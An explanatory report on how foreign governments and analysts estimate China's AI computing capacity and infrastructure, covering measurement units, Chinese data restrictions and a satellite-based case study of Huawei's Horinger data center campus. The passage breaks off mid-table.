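# What outsiders can and cannot see of China's AI computing and critical infrastructure

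## What would a foreign government need to know about China's computing and infrastructure?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. Foreign governments want to know how many of these chips China has, where they are, who uses them and what keeps them supplied with power. The United States has the most obvious interest, since it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, competes with China in AI and has to plan for a possible war. Foreign governments have similar questions about China's critical infrastructure, meaning the power, fuel, transport and communications systems that its economy and armed forces depend on. Outsiders can answer some of these questions well and others hardly at all. A visibility gap is a fact about another state's infrastructure that a government needs to know but cannot establish, or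 can establish only within a wide range.

### AI data centers and their limits

Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues the largest sites from public sources, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that run hardware specialised for AI and have a common hardware owner or operator. One data center may therefore be a single hall or a whole campus, so an observer learns very little from the number of data centers alone.

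The chips are used for training, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers run hundreds of thousands of chips at once to finish in a reasonable time.

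Those chips have to exchange data quickly, so engineers pack them close together, which concentrates their heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet-sized rack of 72 recent chips from the American designer Nvidia uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

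Chips, electricity and cooling each limit what a country can build. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US generation but only 2.5% of China's, so for China as a whole, electricity is probably a looser constraint than chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, pointed out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, three of China's main AI companies, have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. Cooling also matters to outside observers because the equipment is bulky and has to stand outdoors, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies it as the feature that makes large sites discoverable.

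### Units of measurement

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for training and running AI models. Because one chip may be many times faster than another, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training:

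H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

To convert a chip into H100 equivalents (H100e), analysts divide its peak computing performance by the H100's. This unit is convenient but crude, partly because it ignores how quickly a chip moves data in and out of memory. That matters for China's H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China likely bought as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at inference, which means running trained models. A Chinese total in H100e therefore understates how many users those chips can serve.

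The other common measure is IT power, the electricity in megawatts (MW) available to a data center's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. It is easy to confuse with the facility's total power capacity or its average consumption. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, and that average consumption is 60 to 80% of total capacity. A site with 100 MW of IT power might therefore have a total capacity of 120 to 150 MW and consume 72 to 120 MW on average.

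A rule of thumb for converting between the two measures is that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take this figure from Nvidia's server datasheet. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give a breakdown that produces nearly the same figure. Each chip draws 700 watts and its share of the rest of the server draws about 575 more, which comes to 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Storage, network switches and other equipment add about 10%, and Patel and Nishball put the whole cluster at around 150 MW.

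The rule holds for actual H100s, not H100-equivalents (H100e), because newer chips do more work per watt. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 127 MW per 100,000 H100e, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis needs 85 MW, according to Epoch AI's figures. An analyst who has worked out how much power a site uses therefore still has to guess which chips it runs to estimate its computing capacity.

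### Seven things to know about a site

An observer may want to know whether a site exists, where it is, how large it is, whether it is running, which chips it holds, who uses them and for what. Each fact is usually harder to establish than the one before, because it depends on the earlier ones and leaves fewer outward signs.

Even in the United States, analysts can know that a data center exists without knowing where it is. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its researchers then searched satellite images of Madison County until they found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They usually estimate a site's size from the type and number of its cooling units, which indicate how much heat the site can shed and therefore how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI expects such an estimate to fall within a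 factor of 1.4 of the true IT power 80% of the time.

A finished building may still be empty, and heat is one way to tell. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal satellite image in which cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards show up warm. That interpretation comes from SatVu, which sells the images. The site was a bitcoin mine, so although warm equipment is evidence that machines are on, it doesn't show that they are being used for AI.

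The chips sit indoors, so analysts mostly infer them from what the owner is likely to have bought. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a site in Nebraska, shows how much depends on that inference. Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and compute by a factor of four and a half, so an observer who tracked only electricity would miss most of the growth in compute.

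Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative", even though the site is in the United States and has regulatory filings and a well-known owner. Developers often rent computing from other companies under secret terms, and Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

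A foreign government would find it hardest to determine what the chips are used for, since the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that measurements such as power draw may let an inspector distinguish development from deployment. Scher and Thiergart think this is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspector, which is the case a rival government has to worry about.

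The order is not strict, because documents sometimes reveal what a system is for but not where it is. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes Chinese military tenders, including one that requests a DeepSeek model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. That is good evidence of what the buyer intends, but a request for a model does not identify the chips that will run it.

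### How governments collect the evidence

*What is Intelligence?*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines the main kinds of intelligence collection. Imagery intelligence consists of pictures of objects, made with cameras, radar or other sensors. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic transmissions. Human intelligence comes from people, and most of its collectors work openly, as military attachés do. Measurement and signature intelligence uses physical measurements to find or identify targets by their distinctive characteristics. Scher and Thiergart mention one use, geophysical sensing of underground construction. Open-source intelligence draws on public or commercially sold material, such as tenders, company filings and satellite images.

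The categories overlap, because a satellite picture that anyone can buy is both imagery and open source. Arms-control negotiators have a separate term, national technical means, for a state's own satellites and other sensors used to watch another state without that state's help.

Satellite images are best at showing where a site is and how big it is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and expect some trouble even in telling data centers from ordinary industrial buildings. To learn who uses a site and for what, a government depends much more on human sources, intercepted communications and documents.

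### Unknown sites and uncertain ones

A hidden facility is a data center or other site that the observer doesn't know exists. It poses a different problem from a known site whose contents are uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds its analysis of AI agreements around this distinction, because inspectors must know about a facility before they can count its chips, monitor them or, as a last resort, cut the power.

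At a known site, the cooling and power supply cap the number of chips that can run, so an analyst's estimate can be wrong only within limits, which another image may narrow. A hidden site offers no such evidence, so the only upper limit on its chips is the number ever made minus those with known owners. Smaller sites also show weaker outward signs, so the chance of missing one depends heavily on what size the observer cares about.

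A site can be missing from a public catalogue without being hidden. Epoch AI estimates that its database, which consists mostly of American sites, covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Some of the rest may be secret, but much of it is probably at small sites or in countries where Epoch AI has only begun to look.

### What each purpose requires

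No government needs all seven answers for every building. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* explains that American policymakers decide which issues matter, and their needs then guide collection. Four purposes come up most often with China's computing.

| Purpose | What the government most needs to know | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting export controls | China's total compute, its own chip output, and what it gains from legal sales, smuggling and foreign rental | Makes a limit on sales looser or tighter than officials intended |
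| Judging the balance of power | Totals and chip quality on both sides, and how far each can concentrate its chips | Matters little while the gap is wide, and a great deal if it narrows |
| Deterring or planning for conflict | Location, activity and user of particular sites, and the power and communications that serve them | Leaves a vital site off the list or puts the wrong one on it |
| Verifying an agreement | That no undeclared site above the agreed size exists, and what the declared ones are doing | Lets a single missed site defeat the agreement |

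For export controls, the important facts are about the country as a whole. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this was partly out of concern that China's Huawei was becoming a viable competitor to Nvidia. He compared chip performance and estimates of production capacity and concluded that Huawei was not. Satellite images of data centers could not have settled this dispute, because it was about factory output.

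The size of the policy's effect depends on a similar estimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the rule that followed in January. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, found that buying the maximum would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected level for 2026. If the actual level were twice the projection, the same chips would add only about 125%.

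A government can tolerate more error in estimates of China's compute when assessing the balance of power, at least for now. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape that balance worldwide, and Feith told the Senate committee that China has less compute than the United States and its allies, and of lower quality. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, about 2.8 million H100e, could be as high as 4.8 million, but even that is under a quarter of the roughly 20 million in the world, so Feith's conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. A national total is less informative about what any one developer can do, because the concentration of compute can matter as much as the quantity. IAPS reckons that 280,000 H200s, about a tenth of the compute ChinaTalk attributes to China, would have put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2 as it stood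 in March.

Military planners need information about individual facilities. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) recounts that Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then issued a target list of dozens of facilities run by American firms. Drawing up such a list requires addresses and the names of operators, which a national total doesn't include. To predict the effect of a strike, planners also need to know what work the site does and what other sites could take it over.

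Verification is the most demanding of the four because it requires both confidence that no undeclared site exists and knowledge of what the declared ones are used for. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on finding secret buildings. The lower the parties set the threshold for monitoring, the harder the search would be. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring of clusters with at least 16 H100s. By the rule of thumb above, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of what a single modern AI rack uses.

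## Why is China harder to observe than the United States?

Anyone who builds a large data center in the United States has to deal with local authorities, utilities and usually investors, and much of the resulting paperwork is public. Chinese data centers leave records too, but most are in Chinese, the biggest tenant is a private company, and several sources that foreigners relied on have closed since 2021, though some have reopened. People who read Chinese and are willing to search can still find a great deal.

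### The American record

Outsiders can piece together a lot about data centers in the United States. Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is a mix of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary Meta buildings. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated the campus's computing capacity from land-use maps, permits for natural gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of the cooling equipment. It put the site's power use at 691 MW and its cost so far at $18 billion. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch AI combined images of batteries and gas turbines with Elon Musk's social media posts and concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running.

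U.S. securities law also requires Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, as listed companies, to file an annual report, the 10-K, which discloses how much each spends on buildings and equipment. Local opposition to data centers probably helps observers too, because hearings, lawsuits and newspaper stories make public details that a builder would rather keep private. Chinese builders face much less opposition, as CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) reports.

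The American record is incomplete. State and local rules vary, so some construction documents are not public, and Epoch AI expects to miss data centers that no news story, rumour or database mentions. It worries most about sites under 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. Searching also takes time. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute, about a third of the share it covers now. The increase probably reflects new construction and a longer search more than greater openness.

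### Private tenants and unlisted landlords

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its authors, who work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, made their own count building by building. They found more than 1,000 facilities, run by over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts (GW). Chinese operators have set dates for about 20 GW more and announced about another 30 GW. The firm's figure for the United States is 56 GW by the end of 2026.

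The 24 GW covers data centers of every kind, and SemiAnalysis still plans to add data on AI capacity. Vacancy is also high, partly because operators built many of the older halls for small customers rather than for AI. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips China has. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so people who haven't bought it can't check the count. It is also unclear how much of the 15-fold spread comes from real disagreement and how much from analysts counting different things.

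China is harder to observe in large part because ByteDance is private and files no 10-K. ByteDance owns TikTok and Doubao, a chatbot with 345 million monthly users, and Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of the country's finished capacity, or around 5 GW. Three listed rivals, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, reported a combined $20 billion of capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, but that total excludes ByteDance, which spends the most.

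ByteDance also rents nearly all of its data center space, so an analyst who finds the owner of a building still has to find the tenant. The landlords often disclose no more than ByteDance does. Only two Chinese data center landlords, GDS and VNET, have shares listed in the United States, and they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. Several of the largest landlords have never listed shares anywhere. State-owned telecom carriers hold a third of national capacity.

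Fast construction also makes Chinese facilities harder to observe. Builders routinely finish a 100 MW facility in under 12 months, so an analyst who checks a region once a year could miss all of construction, when the foundations, power equipment and cooling are easiest to see.

### The data laws of 2021 and the missing ships

Two laws that took effect in the autumn of 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, gave Chinese organisations new reasons to keep data from foreigners. The laws restrict foreign access to "important" data that bears on national security or key infrastructure, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Data Law Cuts Off Access to Chinese AIS Tracking* (2021).

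The effect first appeared at sea. Ships continuously broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to prevent collisions. Coastal stations pick up the signals, and companies sell the data to traders, banks and port operators, who use it to follow cargoes of coal, oil and iron ore. Satellites can also pick up the signals, but users need coastal stations for crowded waters and frequent updates.

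China's Personal Information Protection Law came into force on November 1, 2021. Reuters reported that month that the law contained no specific guidance on shipping, but that some Chinese providers of AIS ship-tracking data had stopped supplying foreign companies. An employee of Elane, a Beijing company whose AIS platform had about 2.5 million users, told Reuters that the company had recently halted all dealings with foreign entities. VesselsValue, a market intelligence company, estimated that coastal AIS data from Chinese waters fell by 90% between October 28 and November 15. Two other sources put the drop at up to 45%.

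The blackout was temporary, and it mattered much less to anyone with other sources. Kpler (2021), which tracks commodity shipments, found no marked decline in its coverage of tankers in Chinese waters. Of the 683 active liquefied natural gas carriers it followed, only 10 had not reported a position for more than a day, and very few of them had been near China. Kpler sells this service and so had good reason to reassure its customers, but it also explained that it buys AIS data from several suppliers and combines it with other information.

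Chinese state media defended the restrictions on security grounds. According to Daily Maverick, a November 1 report about stations in Guangdong province warned that intelligence drawn from the data "endangers China's economic security". The law firm Reed Smith (2021) says officials worried that foreign intelligence agencies and companies could follow Chinese military vessels and work out the state of the economy from cargo traffic, both of which foreign analysts do try to do.

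Vague rules can close a source quickly, even without a public order. A Chinese company that sells data abroad earns little from each foreign customer but risks a great deal if an official later decides the data was important, so the safe choice is to stop selling.

### Academic and company databases

In 2023 the restrictions extended to documents. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is an online portal estimated to hold over 90% of the scholarly work published in China. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported that CNKI cut off foreign universities from some of its resources on April 1. International users lost access to theses, conference proceedings, the national census and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*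 (2023). The losses varied by institution. Hong Kong Baptist University, for example, kept the theses and yearbooks but lost other databases.

Foreigners also faced new limits on using Qichacha and Tianyancha, which collect information on Chinese companies, and Wind, which supplies financial data. These limits were probably the more serious loss for someone studying data centers, because leases and tenders often name an obscure subsidiary, and a company database is the quickest way to find out who owns it. The China Project nonetheless spoke to researchers who had managed to continue their work.

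HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023) reports the vendor's explanation that the suspension was needed to comply with rules on security assessments for cross-border data transfers, in force since September 2022. China's internet regulator had also been investigating CNKI since June 2022, on the grounds that it held "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing*.

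People with knowledge of the matter gave *The Wall Street Journal* a different reason. According to the Taipei Times (2023), which relayed the report, senior officials had grown alarmed at American research that used public Chinese sources to study sensitive subjects, such as collaboration between the military and private organisations. The research came from groups such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. If that account is right, analysts who publish what they learn from an open source may give officials a reason to restrict access to it.

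CNKI's closure lasted about a year. Access began to return in mid-March 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library (CDL). By April, foreign subscribers could again download theses, technical standards, conference papers, the census and the yearbooks, according to a later update to *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) by East View, CNKI's foreign distributor. These notices cover only CNKI, so they don't show whether the company databases reopened.

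Human sources were harder to replace than documents. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese authorities had raided due-diligence firms, which investigate companies for prospective partners, and expert networks, which connect investors with industry insiders, in some cases on national security grounds. Officials were also reportedly pressing economists and other commentators not to share bad news, which made published commentary less informative.

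### Discontinued statistics

In *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, an analysis for *The Wall Street Journal*, Feng and Douglas (2025) found that Chinese officials have stopped publishing hundreds of data points that researchers and investors once used. The missing series include land sales, foreign investment, cremations, a business confidence index and soy sauce production. In most cases the authorities gave no reason, according to an extract from the analysis in The Living Library.

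The best-known case is youth unemployment. The rate among 16- to 24-year-olds reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, and on August 15 the National Bureau of Statistics announced that it would stop publishing unemployment figures by age group. It cited a need to "further improve and optimise labour force survey statistics", Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. That concern may have been genuine, but it was easy to doubt so soon after a record high. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with a new method that excludes students.

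China's published statistics are also open to doubt. The official growth rate for 2024 was 5%. Fortune (2025) notes that the Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, calculated 2.8%, while Goldman Sachs and Citigroup produced estimates that match the official figure. Competent outsiders' estimates of something as basic as economic growth can therefore differ by almost half.

This hinders the study of China's economy more than the study of its computing, because none of the series named above counts chips or data centers. Land sales are the most relevant, since a new campus needs land, but a provincial or national total would rarely point to a particular site.

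### Supercomputers and the TOP500

The TOP500, published every June and November since 1993, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. Operators take part voluntarily by running a standard set of calculations, the Linpack benchmark, and submitting the result. For years, these submissions gave outsiders measured speeds and technical details for China's largest scientific machines.

In November 2019 China had 227 systems on the TOP500 supercomputer list and the United States had 118 (TOP500, 2019). By June 2024 China's count had fallen to 80, and TOP500 noted that China had reported no new machines. The count fell to 46 in June 2025, again with no new machines, and to 30 in June 2026, when the United States had 162, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Much of the decline happened because faster machines pushed older ones off the list and China had stopped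 submitting new ones.

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting results to the Top500 supercomputer ranking. A Chinese scientist involved in the work said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Reuters later dated the halt to 2023. China seems to have stopped submitting its most powerful machines first. The South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* reported that Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who introduced the benchmark, had received no results for two of them, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

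Because submissions had ended, outsiders lacked reliable measurements of both machines, but they still knew the machines existed. Data Center Dynamics gives estimates of their sustained speeds, about 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight and 1.3 for Tianhe-3, where one exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. It also describes OceanLight, which started up in 2021, as the world's first supercomputer to reach one exaflop. A Chinese computing society publishes a domestic ranking, but its 2024 edition leaves both machines out. The fastest system listed runs at under half an exaflop, and its entry gives no name or location.

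China returned to the TOP500 rankings in June 2026 with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen. It took first place with 2.198 exaflops, displacing the American machine El Capitan, which had 1.809. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors and draws about 42 MW, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was still first in November, but TOP500 (2026) recorded no other big system from China, so the rankings still tell outsiders less about Chinese supercomputing than they once did.

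The list was never a good guide to AI computing in either country. Most American cloud companies don't submit their machines. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cites a study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, who found in 2025 that the first Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. LineShine contains no advanced AI chips and came only fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work. China's withdrawal left analysts knowing less about its science and perhaps its weapons research, since governments use such machines to simulate nuclear explosions, but it hid little about the data centers that train chatbots.

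### What China still publishes

The Chinese government publishes national totals of computing power and targets for increasing them. Government bodies and the armed forces issue tenders, including those the Emerging Technology Observatory collected, and companies that want to sell shares must publish prospectuses and accounts. Most of this material is open to anyone who can read it.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, shows how much outsiders could still learn from available sources after the closures of 2021 and 2023. Strider is an American commercial intelligence firm, and SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American non-profit concerned with technological competition. Strider looked for facilities that Chinese sources call "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", that authoritative sources link to machine learning or similar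 work, and that a Chinese organisation owns. It found 207 announced before March 2025, of which 106 were operating at least in part. An analyst at an institute tied to the Chinese government had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Strider's total was about four fifths of that, though the two counts may not cover the same sites.

Strider recorded each site's name, address, status, opening date, capacity and owners where it could. It found an announced capacity for 170 of the 207 sites, and identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers. At a large center in Chengdu that advertises "smart military" products, Strider identified 49 pieces of foreign software in use as of 2023, including 22 from the United States, but only 11 pieces from Chinese developers.

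The method favours sites whose owners want attention. Of the 318 organisations, 77 were government bodies, mostly local governments and agencies that run high-tech zones, and such bodies tend to announce what they have built. A private landlord that leases a hall to ByteDance may never call it an AI center, and the search would then miss it.

Public documents also show where sites are more reliably than how much computing power they have. Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops of AI computing power, but over half of that came from sites that were not yet operating, and they used the maximum planned capacity even for projects that will take five to ten years to complete. The sources seldom state the numerical precision behind a figure, which can change the figure by a factor of two because a chip does roughly twice as many calculations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit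 ones. An announcement doesn't prove that anyone has installed the chips.

Much of the visibility gap comes from language and effort. Everlyn and colleagues likewise complain that the market settled on two "lazy assumptions", that China is big and that its data centers are empty. Careful reading reveals much less about who the tenants are or which chips are in the racks, but those are often secret in the United States too. China differs in that its largest tenant publishes no accounts, local disputes bring fewer details to light, and foreigners can lose access to a whole database at short notice.

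### Reasons to hide strength and to display it

Any state that competes with another has reasons to look weaker than it is. A rival that underestimates it may relax, and one that doesn't know about a new machine or factory can't easily sanction the suppliers or target the building. According to Asia Financial, Dongarra told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that China had faster computers than the best American ones on the list but kept them off it because Beijing feared tougher measures if it boasted.

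The same state also has reasons to look stronger. Apparent strength may deter an attack, attract customers and investors, or persuade a rival that its sanctions have failed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that, with the LineShine submission, China hoped "to convince the world export controls are useless". Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, was more surprised by China's wish for recognition than by the machine's speed. Beijing can also publicize a machine built from Chinese processors while keeping quiet about systems that depend on foreign chips. Chinese local officials and companies have their own motives for announcing large projects, whatever the central government would prefer.

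A powerful supercomputer is easier to hide than to fake. An operator can keep a machine off the TOP500 by not submitting it, but a place near the top requires a benchmark result and technical details that experts will examine. LineShine's result is therefore much better evidence of computing power than a press release about a planned data center, which takes almost no effort to issue.

When China discloses no new computing systems, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it is hiding them or has none to show. China's domestic supercomputer ranking for 2024, for example, contained no new systems. Data Center Dynamics suggested that the government might be playing down its capacity to avoid sanctions, but also that sanctions might have slowed the country's supercomputer projects.

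## What can satellites show about a known Chinese data center?

Once an analyst knows where a Chinese data center is, satellite images can replace some of the missing paperwork. They show when each building went up, and the analyst can make a reasonable estimate of how much power the computers inside can use from the cooling equipment outside. Estimating the number of chips from that power requires assumptions that images can't check. In November 2026 Epoch AI made both estimates for a campus that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

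### Dating the construction

Epoch AI uses free images from Sentinel-2, a European Union Earth observation mission, to help date land clearing and new buildings. Each pixel covers a square 10 metres across, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a set of interactive charts that use Epoch AI's data. That is far too coarse to show a cooling fan, but the satellites pass over often enough for analysts to tell roughly when builders cleared the land, put up the walls and finished the roof.

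For most of its work, Epoch AI buys commercial images with much finer detail. To identify cooling equipment, it prefers pixels no more than 30 centimetres across, about 1,100 of which would fit in one Sentinel-2 pixel. At this resolution, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building with only the cables showing, while American ones usually stand in the open.

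Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the campus's entry in a public directory of AI data centers, dates the start of land clearing to October 8, 2023. By February 2025, one building was structurally complete, another lacked only some cooling towers, and two more were shells. The directory lists seven high-resolution images of the site, and events can be dated only to the interval between two images. Building 4, for example, didn't seem to be fully running on March 5, 2026, but was running on May 12, so it could have started at any time in those ten weeks.

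### From cooling units to megawatts

Cooling units are a guide to a site's power because almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity is closely related to features visible from above: its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. With those measurements, an analyst can estimate a site's IT power:

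IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

A data center's cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers, so its capacity lies somewhere between IT power (the power the computers use) and the facility's total power. Epoch AI calculates total power by multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which it normally sets at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for others. If a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 can remove 100 MW of heat, its IT power is therefore between 71 and 100 MW.

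This can work well, as it did for a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from those towers and fans. A permit for the building lists the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by standard conversion factors.

Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a site's true cooling capacity in only two cases, and they were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a less direct reference, such as a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI tuned the model on some of this reference data, so the model may be less accurate at new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending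 on how the operator runs it.

The analyst also has to recognise the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The model can't estimate the power of a building with this design, in China or elsewhere.

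### The buildings at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus of three zones, West, South and North, on land where villages used to stand. All three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so someone who judged the buildings only by their exteriors might count them all as AI data centers.

In the August 2026 image, buildings in the South zone have many more rooftop cooling units than the two in the North zone, one of which has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, while the other has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out. The North zone might still be waiting for its equipment, but its roofs had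 not changed for at least six months.

That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW. The images can't show that the buildings are for AI, so Cottier and Bye relied partly on Huawei's own documents, which describe "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

A building with cooling equipment may still be idle. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower, which suggests that the tower was releasing heat. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts". Many satellites record each colour a split second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each. The directory reports such ghosts at three of the four buildings. It also notes cars parked outside one of the three, which is weaker evidence of activity because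 they could belong to construction workers.

The fourth building had shown no sign of operation. The local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" for it went through around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing the servers, so it expects the building to start operating around December 22.

That three-month allowance is consistent with the timing at Building 5 but was too short for Building 4. Building 5 was almost finished on May 12, 2026 and running by August 18, about three months later. Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025 but didn't start until the spring of 2026. An analyst who had considered it finished in February 2025 and added three months would have predicted its start about a year too early.

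### Why the directory lists 170 MW

The cooling equipment on all four buildings could support 286 MW. The directory lists Horinger's current IT power as 170 MW, after two deductions.

To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy of the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. That reduces the total from 286 MW to about 217 MW (the directory lists 216 MW). Epoch AI then excludes the building that isn't running yet, which accounts for 46 MW, leaving 170 MW.

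The occupancy rate is the weaker of the two deductions because it covers a whole development zone, and Huawei's new AI halls could easily be fuller or emptier than the zone as a whole.

The directory also gives the campus a capital cost of $6.4 billion, which is not evidence of what Huawei spent. Epoch AI applies the same rate, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, to every data center, regardless of its chips or country.

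### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, an analyst divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server, network and other equipment. Cottier and Bye estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B were running at Horinger. Dividing 170 MW among these 113,000 chips gives about 1,500 watts each.

No picture shows which chips the buildings contain, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips start work four months after they are sold. The first building was running by June 2025, so its chips would have been sold around February, and the sales estimates implied mostly 910Cs with some 910Bs. They assigned only 910Cs to the three later buildings.

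Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at around 0.76 H100e. The calculation is then simple:

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e

Cottier and Bye's total is 81,000 H100e, which leaves only about 1,200 for all the 910Bs. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

| Step | Result for Horinger | Basis |
|---|---|---|
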